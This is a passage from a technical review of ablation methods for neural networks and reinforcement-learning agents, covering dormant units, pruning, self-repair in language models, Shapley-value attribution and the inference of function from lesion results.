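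Here $h_i(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$. A unit is dormant if $s_i$ is at most a chosen threshold $\tau$. For example, if a layer's four units have average activations of 3.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the layer's average is 1.0, so each unit's score equals its average activation. With $\tau = 0.1$ the last two units are dormant, but only the last is certain to have no effect on the network's output for those inputs. If the third has an outgoing weight of 20, it contributes 2.0 on average to the next unit's sum, which is more than the 1.5 the first unit contributes with a weight of 0.5.

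Sokar and colleagues studied agents that learned Atari games with DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate the return from each possible action. The share of dormant units rose throughout training, and units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. Pruning every dormant unit they found during training did not reduce the agents' performance. They attributed the rise in dormancy mainly to DQN's training targets, which change as the network learns because they depend on its own estimates of future return. Dormancy also increased in an image classifier when they shuffled the labels during training, but decreased when the labels stayed fixed.

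Dormant units may signal trouble for further training even if they don't lower a finished agent's score. A network with many dormant units got worse over time when Sokar and colleagues trained it to copy a better agent, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. Their remedy, ReDo, gives dormant units new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the units can learn again with little change to the network's current output.

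Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, that the measure misjudges units in networks with normalisation layers, several parallel branches, or units that don't output zero for negative sums. They replaced the activation in the formula with the size of the training gradient, which indicates how strongly training would still adjust the unit. This helps in deciding which units to reset, but not in identifying which ones a finished agent can lose, because a unit that already does its job well may receive little gradient and still be essential.

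A gradient of the network's output is closer to what an ablation measures. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *PRIME* (2026) call a unit silent only if both its activation and this gradient are very small. For a small activation $h$ and an output $f$, setting the unit to zero changes the output by roughly

$$f(0) - f(h) \approx -h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}$$

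so the effect is negligible if either factor is close enough to zero and the other isn't very large. Requiring both to be small is therefore stricter than necessary for finding units that an agent can lose.

Having fewer dormant units doesn't make an agent better either. *Reward Inflation* (2026) tested agents whose rewards grew or shrank during training, and the setting with the fewest dormant units had the worst overall result.

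A unit may also look unused because the test never requires it. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) studies units that matter in only one of twenty tasks. Setting idle units aside and bringing them back when needed preserved between 1.2 and 4.6 percentage points more of the rarely needed ability than deleting them. For a control agent, the comparison of actions should therefore include unusual starting positions and the states that damaged agents reach. This comparison can also reveal damage that doesn't lower the return, since a pole-balancing agent may push less precisely and still get a perfect score.

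### Why pruning during training is a different test

Removing weights while an agent is still learning can improve it considerably. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, gradually set the smallest weights to zero during training. Pruning was fast at first and then slowed down. Once a fraction $u$ of the pruning period had passed, the sparsity was

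$$s(u) = s_{\text{final}}\,\bigl[1 - (1-u)^3\bigr]$$

where $s_{\text{final}}$ was usually 95%. Pruning began a fifth of the way through training and ended at four fifths. Halfway through training, $u$ was 0.5 and about 83% of the weights were already gone.

On 15 Atari games, with five training runs each, the best pruned networks scored close to 60% higher than the standard unpruned network with DQN and 50% higher with Rainbow, an extension of DQN. Part of this gain came from starting with wider networks, which performed worse than the standard one without pruning but better with it. Pruning improved DQN only a little with an older, smaller type of network, and it didn't help agents limited to 100,000 interactions with the game. With SAC, an algorithm for continuous control, pruning helped in two of five tasks.

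These results come from networks pruned during training, in which the remaining weights keep adjusting to the loss of the others, so the results don't show that 95% of the weights in a finished, unpruned agent are useless. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also reset the weights that remained after pruning to their initial values and trained that sparse network from the beginning. It did worse than both the gradually pruned network and the unpruned one, which suggests that the removed weights had been useful earlier in training.

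In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ma, Li and colleagues removed random weights once, before training began. In networks with about 109 million weights, this raised returns by up to 40% on difficult simulated walking and running tasks. In networks with about 4.5 million weights, removing a small share of the weights helped slightly, and removing a large share hurt performance. Because the removed weights had not been trained, the gains can't come from deleting units that had learned something harmful. Ma and colleagues attribute the gains to easier training, including less interference between updates.

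Work from 2026 still combines removal with learning. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) gradually shrinks the weights of units it has frozen, then prunes them. It is designed for several agents that learn together. *SPAR* (2026) prunes robot policies, then retrains them to recover lost success, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning.

### Backup and self-repair

Disabling a unit can also have little effect because other parts of the network compensate. In an early example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied GPT-2-small on the recipient-naming task that Li and Janson also used, and identified three attention heads that do most of the copying of the recipient's name into the answer. It measured performance by how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Disabling all three heads reduced this difference by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed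 little before became the main contributors.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured such compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token (its logit) if everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes once later layers have processed the altered input. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose information they use.

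When McGrath and colleagues ablated middle layers, two changes in later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer often contributed more than it had before the ablation, and late feed-forward layers that normally push down the preferred token did so less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training, so practice at coping with missing parts can't explain the recovery. The researchers suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can cope with such failures, but they call this conjecture.

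Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads across several families of models on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the measured change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An experimenter who looked only at the measured loss would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half of what it normally supplies.

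Some of this repair needs no substitute at all. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of it. The model's final normalisation divides the shared total by a number $S$ that reflects its size, and removing a head usually reduces this number to a smaller value $S'$. The remaining contributions then count for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

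If the original logit is 12 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the ratio were 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.075, so removing a helpful head would appear to improve the model. Rushing and Nanda found cases in which zeroing a head with a positive direct effect raised the logit.

Self-repair also varies greatly between tokens, and some heads show no clear relation between their direct effect and the loss from removing them. A fixed correction, such as multiplying every measured loss by three, would therefore not recover the heads' normal contributions.

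A small drop in performance after a removal doesn't prove that later layers compensated for it. Khemais constructed cases with no such compensation, where replacing any one component's value with its value from another input reverses the decision, but removing any one component does not. An experimenter can distinguish the two situations by measuring what the suspected substitutes contribute before and after the removal. Their contributions grow if they compensate for the loss and stay the same if they were already sufficient.

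The experiments on self-repair measured single predictions, but an agent can also recover through its environment if a later push corrects an earlier error. Comparing actions in the same states with and without the removed part also helps distinguish this from compensation inside the network, which leaves the actions nearly unchanged, whereas recovery through the environment follows changed actions.

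### Units that work against the rest

Some units lower the chance of the right action, so removing them can improve the score. Training can leave such units in place because it adjusts all the weights together and usually stops before return reaches its maximum. Some lesions raised the Space Invaders score of the network that Fakhar and Hilgetag studied.

A unit that opposes another can still be useful. Suppose the best push on a leaning pole has a strength of 1.5, and one unit contributes 2.0 while another subtracts 0.5. Removing the second unit would make the push too strong. If the best push were 2.0, removing that unit would help.

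When GPT-2-small has to complete a sentence with a name, two of its attention heads make the correct name less likely. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes that this hurts performance on the task, whereas a similar head in the larger GPT-2-medium makes the wrong name less likely, which helps. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) mentions the hypothesis that the heads in the smaller model guard against overconfident errors. If so, removing them would improve performance on this task but could make mistakes on other text worse. Likewise, if an agent scores higher after an ablation, the experimenter should test it from other starting positions or on other versions of its task before calling the removed units harmful.

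Layers in many language models also seem to oppose each other during normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed that output, the next layer added content similar to what was missing, most strongly in the early part of the network. A layer that normally opposes another can therefore act as its backup when that other layer is removed.

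Scaling a unit's activation is also a good test for harmful competition in an agent. The experimenter can multiply the activation by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and measure return on fresh episodes each time. If the unit is harmful, return should fall as the factor increases. If return rises only at zero, the zero value itself may be causing the improvement. Holding the unit at its average activation instead would help to check this.

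## Predicting the effect of removing several units together

Adding up the losses from removing units one at a time can underestimate or overestimate the loss from removing them together. Suppose an agent has two units, A and B, that can replace each other. Removing either one alone doesn't reduce the return, so the losses add up to zero, but the agent fails completely when both are removed. If the agent instead needs both units, removing either one eliminates the entire return, so the losses add up to 200% of it.

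The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here, the units are the team and the return is the earnings. The calculation starts with all units disabled and switches them on one at a time. If units A and B can replace each other, whichever is switched on first raises the normalised return from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each a Shapley value of one half.

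| | A and B can replace each other | The agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley values are the same for both pairs, even though losing one unit is harmless to the first agent and fatal to the second. They divide the credit sensibly, but they don't predict which removals will do damage. That also requires information about how the units interact. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, measures the interaction between two units by

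$$J_{AB} = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

where $L$ is the loss from removing the units in the subscript. $J$ is 1 for the two substitutes, −1 for the two units that the agent needs together, and 0 if the losses simply add up.

Substitutes also occur in trained networks. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, disabled single units and pairs in the first hidden layer of a small network that recognised 94.6% of handwritten digits. They report that disabling a pair reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two single losses. Disabling one pair made the network misread more than half the sixes that it still recognised with either unit disabled alone. Gains weren't additive either. Removing two other units separately improved the recognition of fives by 3.14 and 0.45 percentage points, while removing both improved it by 5.16.

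Meyes and colleagues describe only a few selected pairs out of the 190 in the 20-unit layer, so the experiment doesn't show how often removing two units together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. The combined loss also can't keep exceeding the sum as more units are removed. Removing four of the units one at a time lowers accuracy by 44.5, 25.4, 14.6 and 11.6 points, and these losses add up to 96.1 points, more than the network's entire accuracy.

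### The Performance Prediction Algorithm

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues developed a way to predict the result of any combination of removals after testing only some of them. They describe each combination by a vector $m$ with one entry per unit, 1 if the unit is intact and 0 if it is disabled. Each unit $i$ has a contribution value $c_i$, and the predicted performance, as a share of the intact agent's, is

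$$\hat P = f(m \cdot c) = f(m_1c_1 + m_2c_2 + \dots + m_Nc_N)$$

The sum $m \cdot c$ is the contribution that remains, and $f$ is a smooth curve that never falls as this contribution grows. Contribution values can be negative, and their absolute values add up to 1.

The algorithm has to find both the values and the curve from the tested combinations. It does so in alternating steps:

1. Start with random contribution values.
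2. Keep the values fixed and fit the curve. Sort the tests by remaining contribution and find the non-decreasing sequence closest to the measured performances, a method called isotonic regression. If four tests in this order scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it replaces the two middle scores with their average, 0.45. Then smooth the resulting steps into a curve.
3. Keep the curve fixed and improve the values. The formula above describes a perceptron, a network with a single unit, whose inputs are $m$ and whose weights are $c$. Train it to reduce the squared difference between predicted and measured performance, then rescale the weights.
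4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The curve adds information that the contribution values lack. Both pairs in the table can have values of ½ and ½, but $f(½) = 1$ for the substitutes, because half the contribution is enough, and $f(½) = 0$ for the units that the agent needs together.

In this model, the severity of an ablation depends only on the total contribution of the units it removes. Removing one unit with a value of 0.40 should do as much damage as removing eight with values of 0.05 each. Two random ablations of 30% of a layer may remove very different amounts of contribution, which would explain why their effects differ. If the model is right, results from different ablations should fall on a single curve when performance is plotted against the contribution removed.

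Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tried the algorithm on their hand-built network of ten neurons, designed to mislead simpler methods. Removing neurons one at a time missed the importance of neurons 4 to 6, because they can stand in for one another. Measuring how closely each neuron's activity followed the network's performance gave a high rank to neuron 9, which has no significant effect on performance. The algorithm identified the importance of all the neurons after ten rounds of fitting. On 230 test combinations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.9978 with measured performance.

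They then applied the algorithm to three of their evolved foraging agents. Each agent has a "command neuron" that switches the network between modes of behaviour, and this neuron received a high contribution value. The four motor neurons received values near zero in the first agent, which has a sensor for its own position. They were important in the other two agents, which lack this information and use feedback from their motor neurons as a kind of memory. On 100 test combinations per agent, the correlations between predicted and measured performance were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967.

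These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the tests ranged from almost no damage to almost complete damage, and a high correlation is easy to get when results run from full success to total failure. A prediction based only on whether the command neuron is intact might also have done well. A harder test would compare the algorithm with simple rules like this one, using only combinations with the same number of disabled neurons.

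### How concentrated the contributions are

Contribution values also make it possible to measure how far an agent is from Lashley's equipotentiality. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues define a localisation index as the standard deviation of the contribution values divided by the largest value it could have:

$$L = \frac{\operatorname{std}(c_1,\dots,c_N)}{\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}}$$

The index is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron contributes everything. It was 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47 for the three agents.

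These scores are easier to interpret alongside simple cases. In a network of ten neurons, the index is 0.67 if two neurons share the whole contribution equally, 0.51 if three do, and 0.33 if five do. The first two agents have ten neurons each. The first agent's score is about what two or three equally contributing neurons would give, and the second's is about what four or five would give. The third agent's network is about twice as large, and four equally contributing neurons would give it an index of 0.46. None of the three agents is close to equipotentiality, and none depends on the command neuron alone.

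### Where a single curve fails

Some networks don't fit the model, whatever the contribution values. Suppose half an agent's return requires A or B, and the other half requires both C and D. Removing A alone leaves the return unchanged and removing C alone halves it, so C must have a larger contribution value than A. But an agent with only A left earns half its return, while one with only C left earns nothing, so A must have a larger value than C. More test data would not help in this example, although Aharonov-Barki and colleagues expect networks with more redundancy and more complex interactions to need more of it.

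Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used a more flexible formula, with a separate term for every group of units. For the agent just described it is

$$P = \tfrac12\,(A + B - AB) + \tfrac12\,CD$$

where each letter is 1 if the unit is intact and 0 if it is disabled. The formula is exact for any network, but in general it has $2^N$ terms. Kaufman and colleagues therefore keep only the largest. They applied it to five yeast genes that help repair damaged DNA, using 21 measured combinations of the possible 32 and predicting the rest, and were able to reduce 32 terms to six. All six contained the same gene, so the formula predicts no repair at all without it. For a control agent with 700 hidden units, nobody could measure or even list all the terms, and choosing the largest would require knowing in advance where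 to look.

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues describe functional contribution analysis, a successor to the Performance Prediction Algorithm, in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003). Like that algorithm, it chooses contribution values to predict the effects of combined removals as accurately as possible. On evolved agents, its predictions were significantly better than those based on single removals. The researchers also used it to analyse individual connections and find the most important ones.

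### Shapley values for a whole network

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which extends the two-unit calculation to whole networks. Let $v(S)$ be the performance of the agent when only the units in the set $S$ are intact. For a network with $N$ units, the Shapley value of unit $i$ is

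$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\Bigl[v\bigl(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\bigr) - v\bigl(S_i(R)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all $N!$ orders $R$ in which the experimenter could switch the units on, and $S_i(R)$ contains the units that come before $i$ in that order.

This is the only way to divide the performance among the units that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the total that the units produce together.
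- **Symmetry:** two units that make the same difference to every combination have the same value.
- **Null unit:** a unit that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Additivity is useful here because an agent's return often combines several rewards. If an agent earns points for reaching goals and loses points for collisions, each unit's value for the return is its value for the goal points plus its value for the collision penalties.

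The experimenter can't try every order, since even 20 units can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. According to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, earlier versions of the method required knowing or approximating the network's performance under all combinations of removals. Sampling random orders avoids this requirement. If two units are substitutes, each adds either 0 or 1 in a given order, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of a unit's estimated value is therefore 0.05 with 100 orders and about 0.016 with 1,000. In models of brain networks, *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* reports a correlation of 1 between estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 orders.

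Even with sampling, the method takes a lot of computation for an agent. With 700 hidden units, sampling 1,000 orders means testing 700,000 damaged networks. Running each for ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps takes as many as 7 billion steps, almost 9,000 times the 800,000 used to train each of the cart and pendulum agents.

Another approach is to measure fewer combinations and predict the rest. Kaufman and colleagues did this with published experiments on a small worm that finds food by following chemicals. Other researchers had used a laser to destroy sensory neurons in 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs. Kaufman and colleagues predicted the missing results with a regression model. When they left out each measured result in turn and predicted it from the others, the model explained 65 to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical. They point out that the Shapley values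 should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because averaging over many combinations partly cancels the errors. Accurate Shapley values therefore don't guarantee an accurate prediction for any particular removal.

Averaging over all orders also gives every level of damage the same weight, because a unit is equally likely to come at any position. In a layer of 100 units, only a tenth of the weight falls on cases where fewer than ten other units are disabled, so the Shapley value mostly describes what a unit does in a badly damaged network. An experimenter interested in small ablations could average over those alone, but the values would no longer add up to the total effect of disabling the whole layer.

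### A Space Invaders agent in detail

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single removals with Shapley analysis in their evolved Space Invaders network, which scored 337 on average when intact. The network has 19 neurons: 12 inputs, six outputs (one for each action) and one in between. The inputs, numbered −1 to −12, receive a compressed description of two successive images of the game. Fifty-one connections link the neurons, and some of them form loops. To disable a neuron, Fakhar and Hilgetag cut all its connections.

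One study removed every neuron and every connection separately and recorded 512 scores for each. It then sampled 1,000 removal orders to estimate the Shapley values, which required about 70,000 different combinations of removals and over a million games. The two methods gave different results for some of the most important parts.

| Part of the network | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
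|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Little change | Highest of all neurons |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | Largest loss of all | Highest of all connections |
| Connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 | Little change | Large and negative |

Removing neurons one at a time suggested that inputs −1 and −9 were the most important. It also suggested that neurons 4 and −5 reduced the agent's performance, because the score rose when either was removed. Shapley analysis gave neither of these a notable negative value and identified neuron −4 as the harmful one.

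Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did severe damage, while cutting all 11 of its connections did almost none. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the reason by recording the neurons' activity. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Neuron −4 excites it, and the self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the agent mostly stands still. If the connection from neuron −4 is also missing, nothing excites neuron 0 and the agent plays normally again.

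A simplified version shows how this produces a negative Shapley value. In it, the agent scores 0 if only the self-connection is missing and 1 in the other three cases, so it scores 1 with both connections cut. If the self-connection is restored first, the score stays at 1 after both steps. If the input is restored first, the score falls to 0, then returns to 1 when the self-connection is restored. Averaging each connection's effect on the score over the two orders gives the self-connection a value of ½ and the input a value of −½.

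This mechanism explains the connections' values better than it explains why neuron 0 ranks first, because disabling neuron 0 cuts the harmful input along with the self-connection. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network does little, so its high value must come from networks in which other neurons are also missing. Perhaps an output neuron without connections still competes with the others at a constant level of activity, so "do nothing" could win once other damage has weakened the alternatives. Fakhar and Hilgetag did not test this.

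#### What the fully disabled network scores

Fakhar and Hilgetag write that the Shapley values add up to 337, the score of the intact network. This is true only if the network scores zero with everything disabled. In any order, the gains from switching on the units add up to the difference between the last score and the first:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(\text{all units}) - v(\text{no units})$$

In the simplified example, the agent works perfectly both intact and with both connections cut, so the two Shapley values add up to 0. The usual definition of the Shapley value assumes that $v(\text{no units})$ is zero. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) treats a network with a whole layer removed as performing randomly, and a classifier that guesses or a player that presses random buttons doesn't score zero. The experimenter therefore has to measure the fully disabled network's score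 and subtract it from all the other scores.

Fakhar and Hilgetag don't report the agent's score with every connection cut. The output neurons couldn't respond to the game, so the agent would presumably repeat a single action. If that action is "do nothing", the score is probably zero and the values add up to 337. If it is firing, the agent may hit some of the aliens. If it scored 129, like the network with shuffled weights, the values would add up to 208, and a unit with a value of 80 would supply 38% of the total instead of 24%. The ranking of the units would stay the same.

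#### Measuring interactions between connections

A Shapley value is an average over all combinations, so it doesn't show which other units a unit depends on. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also measured interactions, using a definition that Kaufman and colleagues had described:

$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i,\bar j} - \phi_{j,\bar i}$$

Here $\phi_{(ij)}$ is the Shapley value of the two units when they are always switched on or off together, and $\phi_{i,\bar j}$ is the Shapley value of unit $i$ when unit $j$ stays disabled. The interaction $I$ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for two substitutes and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for two units that the agent needs together. These signs are the reverse of those for $J$, which measures losses. $J$ also compares removals from an otherwise intact network, while $I$ averages over all states of the other units.

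The strongest positive interaction was between neuron 0's self-connection and its input from neuron −4. Neuroscientists call this pattern the Sprague effect, after experiments in which a second brain injury restored an ability that a first had taken away. Fakhar and Hilgetag found several other pairs that behaved this way, but these are less certain. To limit computation, they sampled only 100 orders per connection, and they considered only interactions more than two standard deviations from the average, a threshold they call arbitrary. If the estimates were normally distributed, chance alone would place dozens of the 1,275 pairs of connections beyond that threshold.

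### Larger networks

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) reduced the computation enough to analyse 17,216 units in Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. They disabled units in random order and stopped once performance fell below a threshold, assuming that the remaining units would make no further difference. They also stopped sampling units that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut made the calculation about ten times faster. Holding the ten highest-ranked units at their average output lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and holding the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random units had no effect.

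The first shortcut could fail for an agent like the Space Invaders player. Removing the self-connection lowers the score so much that the calculation might stop before it reaches another connection whose removal restores the agent's performance.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley analysis to the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which has 56 billion weights by their count. They treated each of its 256 experts as one unit, because analysing the neurons separately would have taken far too much computation. The analysis sampled 1,000 orderings of the experts and took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

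When Dixit and colleagues removed one of the eight experts in the first layer, average accuracy on their arithmetic, language and geography questions fell by 16% from 87.8%. Removing the other seven made no significant difference. The researchers then ranked the experts by their contributions to plain arithmetic and tested the ranking on school mathematics word problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%.

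| Experts removed | Effect on the word problems |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked expert | Slight improvement |
| The 5 lowest-ranked | Accuracy fell by 4% on average |
| The 70 lowest-ranked | Accuracy fell by 14% |
| One high-ranked expert | About the same loss as the 70 lowest-ranked |
| The 40 highest-ranked | No problems solved |

The ranking carries over from plain sums to word problems. But Dixit and colleagues compared only the top of the ranking with the bottom, so it is unclear how much accuracy the model would keep if 40 randomly chosen experts were removed. They also measured single answers, not an agent's return over many steps.

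Their experiments with small digit classifiers suggest that training affects how concentrated the units' contributions are. They trained networks with 200 hidden units, ten times with each training method. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 highest-ranked units reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, the network kept 50% accuracy after losing its top 40 units, and removing the other 160 slightly reduced accuracy. Two agents with the same return could therefore have quite different loss curves as units are removed, because of a training setting that has no visible effect on the intact agent.

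Dixit and colleagues note that their analysis measures how much a unit contributes to an output but doesn't explain how. They left interactions between units for later work.

### Predicting untested combinations

Tomaszewski studied whether a model can learn interactions from some pairs of components and predict the losses from removing untested pairs. He built artificial networks with 24 components, including pairs whose members could replace each other and pairs that worked only together. The model received the loss from removing each component alone and from removing a growing number of pairs. As the number of pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error for untested pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses rose from 0.629 to 0.883. These are averages over 30 networks.

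The model reliably identified components that could replace each other, but not those that worked only together. When Tomaszewski used its predictions to choose a change to the network, the results were not significantly better than those from a simpler method that used the measured removals directly. All the networks had a known, modular structure, and trained agents are probably harder to predict.

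Testing pairs can also miss interactions among larger groups of units. Llama-3.2-1B collapsed only when Qin and colleagues disabled all four of its critical units, so a prediction from single units and pairs would have missed the collapse. An agent with 700 hidden units has 244,650 pairs, about 57 million groups of three and about 10 billion groups of four. An experimenter can test only a tiny share of these larger groups, and needs some other clue about which units interact to choose which groups to test.

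## What the losses reveal about internal structure

Knowing what individual units do would help an experimenter guess which ones interact. Researchers often use ablation itself to learn what units do. When disabling some units destroys one ability and leaves another intact, the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that those units are responsible for the lost ability. Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain injuries, have long debated this kind of inference, and they distinguish between single and double dissociations.

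In a single dissociation, disabling part of the network harms performance on task X but not on task Y. This may mean only that X tolerates less damage. Suppose an agent has 100 interchangeable units and needs 80 of them for X but only 40 for Y. Disabling any 40 units leaves 60, so the agent fails at X and succeeds at Y, even though no unit is specific to either task.

A double dissociation adds a second injury with the opposite effect, which rules out this explanation. Let $r$ be the number of working units in such an agent, and let performance on the two tasks be $g(r)$ and $h(r)$, neither of which falls as $r$ grows. If injury A does more harm to X than injury B does, then

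$$g(r_A) < g(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A < r_B \;\Rightarrow\; h(r_A) \le h(r_B)$$

so A must do at least as much harm to Y as B does. If B actually does more harm to Y, the two tasks can't both depend on a single stock of interchangeable units. Neither task has to escape unharmed for this argument to work, as long as the injury that is worse for X is the milder one for Y.

Even a double dissociation shows only that the two tasks depend on partly different units, not what those units do. Units whose loss ruins performance on only one task might supply a signal needed for that task, such as the pole's speed. The argument also assumes that both sets of units were disabled in copies of the same network. An experimenter who picks the two sets from many candidates because their effects are opposite has to confirm those effects on new episodes.

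### The claim that each layer has its own skill

Meyes and colleagues inferred from their loss curves that the first layer represents how to swing a pole up and the second how to control a cart. Damage to the first layer hurt both swing-up agents but mostly spared the balance agent, while damage to the second hurt both cart agents but mostly spared the pendulum agent. The three agents are separately trained networks that each perform only one of the tasks, so this apparent double dissociation could also arise if each training run left spare units in a different layer for reasons unrelated to the task.

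A pattern like this could also arise by chance. Suppose each layer of each agent were fragile or tolerant at random, with equal probability. Each layer would then have eight possible patterns across the three agents, and three of them would suggest a skill: only the two swing-up agents fragile (swinging up), only the two cart agents fragile (controlling the cart), or all three fragile (balancing). Both layers would suggest a skill in 9 of 64 cases, or 14% of the time.

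The inference is also flawed because a layer can be involved even if disabling part of it doesn't change the score. The second layer gets all its information about the cart and the pole through the first, so the balance agent can't control its cart without the first layer. The unchanged score after disabling half of that layer shows only that the other half is enough. A proper test would train one network on both the pendulum and balance tasks, repeat the training several times, and disable the same share of each layer.

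*Ablation of a Robot's Brain* had already claimed "clear localization of function" in 2018, on different evidence. Its robot moves a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. The experimenters divided the layer just before the outputs into ten groups of units, set one group at a time to zero, and recorded how the robot's sideways movement and rotation changed on 24 images. They did this for five training runs, which gave 50 ablations. A clustering algorithm sorted these into six types, each found in at least four of the five runs. Ablations of one type shifted the movement in the same direction on every image.

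That consistency is probably weak evidence of what the network learned. Units in this layer never have negative activations, so a unit with a positive weight to the "left" output can only push the robot to the left, and removing it can only shift the movement to the right. Groups of such units would behave similarly even with random weights. Repeating the analysis on untrained networks would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

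### Correlations and activation paths

Meyes and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each unit's activation and the agent's push over an episode. In the intact cart-pole swing-up agent, these correlations were mostly weak, and most of the 5% ablations barely changed the correlations or the return. Disabling units 100 to 119 made the agent fail, and the correlations for the remaining units became much stronger and more varied. This fitted their hypothesis that an agent does badly when single units are closely tied to particular pushes.

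Disabling units 270 to 289 also made the agent fail, but the paper's account of this case is inconsistent. It first describes a general increase in correlation, then unusually small values, which it explains by extending the hypothesis to weak correlations. The other tasks add further exceptions, leaving a hypothesis that could fit almost any result. The balance agent kept a high return only when the correlations were weak and uniform, while the pendulum agent had higher returns when they were stronger and more varied.

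The changes in correlation may also be a consequence of the failure. Suppose a unit's activation is the pole's angle plus the cart's position, the two vary independently, and the push depends only on the angle. If the standard deviation is $\sigma_\theta$ for the angle and $\sigma_x$ for the position, the strength of the correlation between activation and push is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_x^2}}$$

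With $\sigma_x = 1$, this is 0.10 while the agent keeps the pole nearly still ($\sigma_\theta = 0.1$) and 0.89 once the pole swings widely ($\sigma_\theta = 2$). The unit behaves the same way in both cases. An experimenter could remove this effect by feeding the damaged network the observations recorded while the intact agent was playing.

Meyes and colleagues followed the activations over time with UMAP, which turns all of a layer's activations at one step into a point on a flat map and places similar steps close together. In the intact swing-up agent, the points follow one path while the pole rises, then jump to another when the cart reaches the end of the rail and the agent has to steady the pole. During balancing, they switch between two paths, one for each direction of movement. These paths merge when the pole is almost still and separate again when it starts to fall.

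After one ablation, apparently in the first layer, the points strayed slightly from the intact path from the start, left it completely soon after the pole came up, and never formed the two balancing paths. After an ablation in the second layer, they ended up in a ring while the pole spun. Meyes and colleagues conclude that leaving the path makes the agent fail. But a falling pole also produces unfamiliar observations, which lead to unfamiliar activations, so the points may leave the path because the agent is already failing. The slight early difference is better evidence because it appeared before the agent failed, although the disabled units' zeros could have caused that difference.

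The first of these two cases also conflicts with the claim about the layers. The agent with the damaged first layer could still swing the pole up, and did so again after dropping it, but it could no longer keep the pole up.

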